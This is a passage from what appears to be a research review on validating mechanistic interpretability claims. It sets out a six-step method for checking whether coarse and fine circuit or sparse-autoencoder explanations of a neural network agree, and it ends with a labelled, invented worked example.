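The translation removes the conflict by matching this intervention to a more complicated one. In the second model, the researcher must set the variable to true and also rewrite the rule for the answer so that the answer depends only on the second pair. Whether the models make the same predictions depends on which translations are allowed. If any translation is allowed, the theorem about non-linear maps applies again and agreement means almost nothing. A pluralist therefore needs limits on translation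 in addition to interventional agreement, and must set those limits before comparing the results.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match in outputs under intervention doesn't reveal where the network represents each coarse variable. For some purposes this doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. The location matters more to someone who wants to edit a network, since they need to know which weights to change.

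*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Sun and Toneva tested an approximation of this standard on 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and all were at least 96% accurate. Sun and Toneva compared internal activations to score the similarity of each pair of algorithms, with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Networks that behave almost identically can therefore work in measurably different ways. This standard also depends on which maps are allowed, because with unrestricted maps nearly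 every network would implement every algorithm.

Researchers have to test case by case whether circuits that look different are equivalent. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges often worked equally well on each other's inputs, which suggests that they describe the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

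## Which checks can be run on a circuit or feature analysis?

Nobody seems to have published a tool that tests whether a coarse and a fine explanation of the same behaviour agree. Most of the parts exist, though, and a researcher could assemble them into six steps. Repeated runs, joint ablation, random baselines and tests on untrained networks are established practice, although researchers usually apply them to one level at a time. Refinement error and non-creation come from computer vision. They could be applied to circuits by analogy, but this still needs testing. Writing down claims before seeing results is common in psychology but rare in interpretability.

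### Step 1: Write down the levels and the map

Before extracting anything, the researcher lists the units at each level and makes a table that assigns every fine unit to one coarse unit, to several, or to none. They also record which interventions match across levels, the kind of ablation they will use, and the score that will count as a failure. This has to come first because Sutter and colleagues showed that a map chosen freely afterwards can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network.

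*Explanation Multiplicity* is one of the few studies to have done this. It preregistered its analysis plan, along with a program that turns each circuit into a claim at three levels of detail. The coarsest claim says whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers. The next adds how many components the circuit has, and the finest adds which parts of the input matter most. Using a language model to write these claims would have added variation of its own. Each claim about a circuit only adds detail to the one before, so the three always agree, and their agreement is not evidence.

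A measure fixed in advance can still be a poor one. The preregistered measure that failed in *HiPACE* depended mostly on family size, because a family with K members has a chance score of 1/K. Zhang and colleagues had to develop another measure.

This step takes no computing time. It is easy to do badly, by writing claims so vague that no result could contradict them.

### Step 2: Measure nesting

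Where both levels are partitions, the one-way refinement error gives the share of each fine unit that lies outside its coarse unit. For neurons and blocks this is always zero, so the question is whether the two circuits fit together:

excess = (circuit neurons inside circuit blocks / all circuit neurons) − (circuit blocks / all blocks)

If 90% of the circuit's neurons lie inside 22 of the 26 blocks, that is only about 5 percentage points more than an even spread across the blocks would give. If 60% lie inside three blocks, the excess is about 48 points.

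For overlapping latents, the researcher can use the coverage and reconstruction scores instead. These scores need cutoffs. Cao and colleagues use ranks to avoid choosing a cosine cutoff. They accept a pair only if the parent's and child's directions are both among the five in the dictionary that best match a probe for the child's concept.

A low excess could mean that the coarse circuit lacks a block it needs, or that the fine circuit contains many neurons that don't matter. A latent that fits two parents equally well may be a true overlap, like "blue square". If so, no claim is wrong, and the map should allow two parents.

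A circuit that contains nearly every block passes these checks trivially. So does a very active latent, or any method that forces nesting, such as a Tree SAE or the pruning method of Haider and colleagues. Once the circuits exist, calculating the excess only requires counting. Measuring coverage requires one pass over a sample of text, and calculating the reconstruction score requires one linear probe per child.

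### Step 3: Count coarse units with no fine support

Non-creation requires every coarse unit to have a source at the fine level. Finding one circuit neuron in a block is too easy, so it is better to measure how much of the block's effect those neurons account for:

support(U) = effect of ablating U's circuit neurons together / effect of ablating all of U

If ablating a block lowers the behaviour's score by 8 and ablating only its 200 circuit neurons lowers it by 6, the block's support is 6/8, or 0.75. That result is meaningful only if ablating 200 random neurons from the same block lowers the score much less. The score for the whole circuit is the share of its coarse units whose support falls below the cutoff the researcher set in step 1, such as 0.5.

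Low support may mean that the fine analysis left something out, such as neurons that back each other up. It may also mean that the coarse claim is wrong, because removing a whole block can disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the behaviour. The ratio is unreliable when the block's total effect is close to zero, as it would be for a block whose features oppose each other.

A large enough fine circuit always passes, because including every neuron gives a support of exactly 1. The check needs three ablation runs per coarse unit: one for the whole unit, one for its circuit neurons and one for the random neurons. A circuit of 24 components therefore takes 72 runs over the test prompts. Nobody appears to have published such a count for a real model.

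### Step 4: Repeat the analysis and record each boundary's range

For each unit, the researcher records how often it returns and how long it lasts:

repeatability(u) = runs whose circuit contains u / all runs

range(u) = the thresholds over which u stays in the circuit

Repeating an extraction is established practice. Recording a range for each unit is an idea borrowed by analogy from saliency in image segmentation, but some studies already do something similar. Li and Subramani varied how many examples a unit had to appear in before it joined the task circuit. When they raised this threshold from 50% to 85%, the average component circuit still covered 60.8% of each example's components under EAP-IG. The neuron circuit covered less than 2% of each example's neurons at 75% and almost none at 85%, so strict thresholds leave hardly any neuron circuit to compare with the component circuit.

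An analysis can pick out different units even when the underlying computation is the same. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved their pruning threshold one step up or down, circuit size changed by a factor of two to three, but transfer efficiency changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. Running each circuit on the others' test prompts can show whether the computation differs too. If the circuits are interchangeable, the researcher should drop any claim that one set of edges is unique.

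Changing only the random seed is a weak test. The seven choices in *Explanation Multiplicity* included the ablation method, the evaluation metric and the size threshold. On indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, 7,561 of the 15,840 combinations produced a circuit. The study then calculated how often two combinations lead to different claims:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of combinations, n is the number that lead to a given claim, and the sum is over the distinct claims. If six of ten combinations lead to "early layers" and four lead to "late layers", the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.53.

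| What the claim includes | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| layers only | 57% |
| layers and circuit size | 73% |
| layers, circuit size and parts of the input | 77% |

Coarser claims were more stable, as they must be when claims nest, but even the coarsest flipped more than half the time. At the middle level, the two most common claims were that the behaviour occurs in early layers and that it occurs in late layers. Holding the metric fixed reduced the flip rate from 73% to 59%, while holding the seed fixed barely changed it. The study covers one model and one task, and just over half of the circuits came from a single metric, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

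Very large circuits are trivially stable. In the same study, every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 edges gave the same claim.

The compute required varies widely. Haider and colleagues' method takes under six minutes on GPT-2, so running it with five seeds takes about half an hour, while Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 10 GPU-hours per circuit. When Haider and colleagues ran five seeds on Llama 3.2 1B, the runs selected very similar attention heads.

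### Step 5: Compare interventions

The researcher chooses interventions at the finest level, translates them upwards with the map from step 1, and compares the results of the fine explanation with the network, the coarse explanation with the network, and the two explanations with each other. The third comparison can't replace the first two, because both explanations may share a mistake. Adding up errors across levels can't replace them either, because that works only with a suitable distance measure and matching interventions.

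Some interventions should ablate several units together. For two units, the interaction is

I(u, v) = effect of ablating both − effect of u alone − effect of v alone

An interaction of zero means that the single results predicted the joint one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a nonzero interaction from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Three attention heads normally move the right name to the output. Ablating all three reduced the model's preference for that name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

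Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant unit to any method that scores units one at a time in the intact model. They therefore remove a known set of units S first and measure the change in every other unit's effect:

growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect in the intact model

One check is to remove three heads, rank the remaining heads by growth, and measure how well the ranking separates the eight backup heads from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the score to 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads, not just on disturbing the model.

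This check takes two reference runs plus two runs for each of the 141 remaining candidate heads, 284 in total. Testing every pair of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would take 10,296 joint ablations and would still miss effects that appear only when three or more heads are ablated together.

Gong and colleagues worked only with attention heads, but the method could also work across levels. A researcher would remove the whole coarse circuit and then look for growth among the fine units outside it. With hundreds of thousands of neurons, the researcher would have to test them in groups or use a gradient approximation, which did almost as well as the exact method on heads.

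*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablates units of two sizes. It groups attention heads into communities using only the model's weights. In six models, it compares the effects of ablating five known induction heads, the rest of their community, and the whole community. The effects of ablating the two parts did not add up to the effect of ablating the whole community, which the paper interprets as redundancy that tests of single heads miss.

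The parts of a model outside the circuit need testing too. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) removed each of six published circuits from its model and tested whether the rest of the model still had information about the task. If the rest has none, its scores on individual examples should be statistically independent of the full model's. The two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed this test. Of the four found in trained models, only the induction circuit passed, so the other three were incomplete.

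Méloux and colleagues have released a software package that computes their Causal Abstraction Error for explanations written as causal models. It randomly chooses how many variables to set, which ones, and to what values. A researcher has to supply the map between the coarse and fine models, and the score can't show whether someone built that map to pass the check.

If the coarse and fine explanations disagree, the researcher should first check that the interventions match. Disagreements will be rare if the coarse model predicts very little or if the researcher tests it only with single ablations. Around 30 sampled interventions may be enough, unless errors are rare.

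### Step 6: Compare with chance and with an untrained network

Every score from steps 2 to 5 needs a baseline. The researcher generates random versions of the analysis, computes the same score for each, and calculates

p = (1 + random versions that score at least as well) / (1 + all random versions)

With 500 random versions, the smallest possible value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits is an established check, but often a weak one. All 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested beat 100 random sets with the same number of edges. But a random set of edges may not connect the input to the output, so beating it proves little. Shi and colleagues found that the circuits they studied were far from random, including those that failed the stricter tests.

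Random hierarchies are less common. For two levels of a circuit, the researcher could shuffle which fine units belong to which coarse unit, keeping the number and size of the groups the same, then repeat steps 2, 3 and 5. The closest published example is in *HiPACE*, which regrouped nouns at random but kept the family sizes the same. The original families scored better than all 500 random versions on the main measures, but not clearly better on a different measure at layer 11 (p = 0.108), which shows that the test can fail. The random families weren't matched for word frequency or spelling similarity, so those could still explain part of the result.

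Real and random circuits have to match in size within each comparison, not just on average. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, real circuits were more stable than random ones of equal size, with flip rates of 27% and 42%. Real circuits seemed less stable in the overall averages, at 73% against 68%, because large random circuits touch every component and always lead to the same claim, which lowered the random average.

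The same analysis can also be run on an untrained network as a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the latents were about as easy to label as those from trained models, and the reconstructions were about as good. Nesting scores therefore also need to be compared with scores from an untrained network.

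Another option is to keep the trained network and randomise the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave latents random directions or random activation patterns and limited how far training could change them. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

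Good scores on these tests are clearly weak evidence that the latents match the network's own features, but the result is less damning than it looks because one of the three baselines could still adjust its directions during training. Each direction could move until its cosine with its random starting direction fell to 0.8, which allows a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the start.

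Each of these SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU. Shuffling a hierarchy takes almost no compute for step 2, but steps 3 and 5 require new ablations for every shuffled version.

### Reading a failure

When two levels fail one of the checks, comparing each with the network narrows down the cause:

| Coarse predictions | Fine predictions | What is probably wrong |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | the map, or nothing if the units truly overlap |
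| wrong | right | the coarse claim |
| right | wrong | the fine claim |
| wrong | wrong | both claims, even if they agree with each other |

A researcher can tell a wrong map from a true overlap by ablating the disputed fine unit and checking which possible parent's function is impaired. If only one parent is affected, the map probably assigned the unit to the wrong parent. If both are affected, the unit belongs to both, and assigning it to only one would make the map worse. This test works only if the ablation is specific enough, since removing a large unit may impair every function.

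### A constructed case

The numbers in this example are invented. Neurons 1 to 4 are in MLP block A, and neurons 5 to 8 are in MLP block B. Of the three candidate latents, latent 1 uses neurons 1 and 2, latent 2 uses neurons 3 and 4, and latent 3 uses neurons 5 and 6. Neurons 7 and 8 belong to no latent and have no effect on the behaviour. The behaviour's normal score is 10.

| Ablated units | Score | Score if single effects added up |
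|---|---|---|
| latent 1 | 10 | |
| latent 2 | 6 | |
| latent 3 | 10 | |
| block A | 6 | 6 |
| block B | 10 | 10 |
| latents 1 and 3 | 4 | 10 |
| blocks A and B | 0 | 6 |

Suppose the researcher stops after the first five rows. They claim that block A and latent 2 matter, and that block B and latents 1 and 3 do not. They assume that the remaining 6 points come from other parts of the network.

The two claims are fully consistent. Every latent lies inside one block, so the refinement error is 0. With so few neurons, though, three random pairs would also nest about 9% of the time (3 in 35). Block A has full support, because ablating latent 2 has the same effect as ablating the whole block. Both circuits stay the same at any threshold up to 4 points, and the latents' effects predict the blocks' effects exactly.

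The mistake is visible in the last two rows. Ablating latents 1 and 3 together lowers the score by 6 points, although ablating either one alone doesn't lower it. The network gets 4 points from latent 2, and another 6 if either latent 1 or latent 3 is active. The researcher could have found this without trying every pair. With block A removed, ablating latent 3 lowers the score from 6 to 0, so its growth is 6.

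The researcher must therefore withdraw the claims that block B plays no part and that latents 1 and 3 play no part, along with the assumption that the other 6 points come from elsewhere. They can still claim that latent 2 contributes 4 points. They can also say that block A is enough on its own, since the score stays at 10 without block B.

A better explanation would treat latents 1 and 3 as a single unit that works if either latent does. This changes the map, so the researcher should test the new version on new prompts. The new unit contains neurons 1, 2, 5 and 6, two in each block, which raises the refinement error from 0 to 0.25. The corrected explanation therefore fails the nesting check, even though the wrong one passed it.
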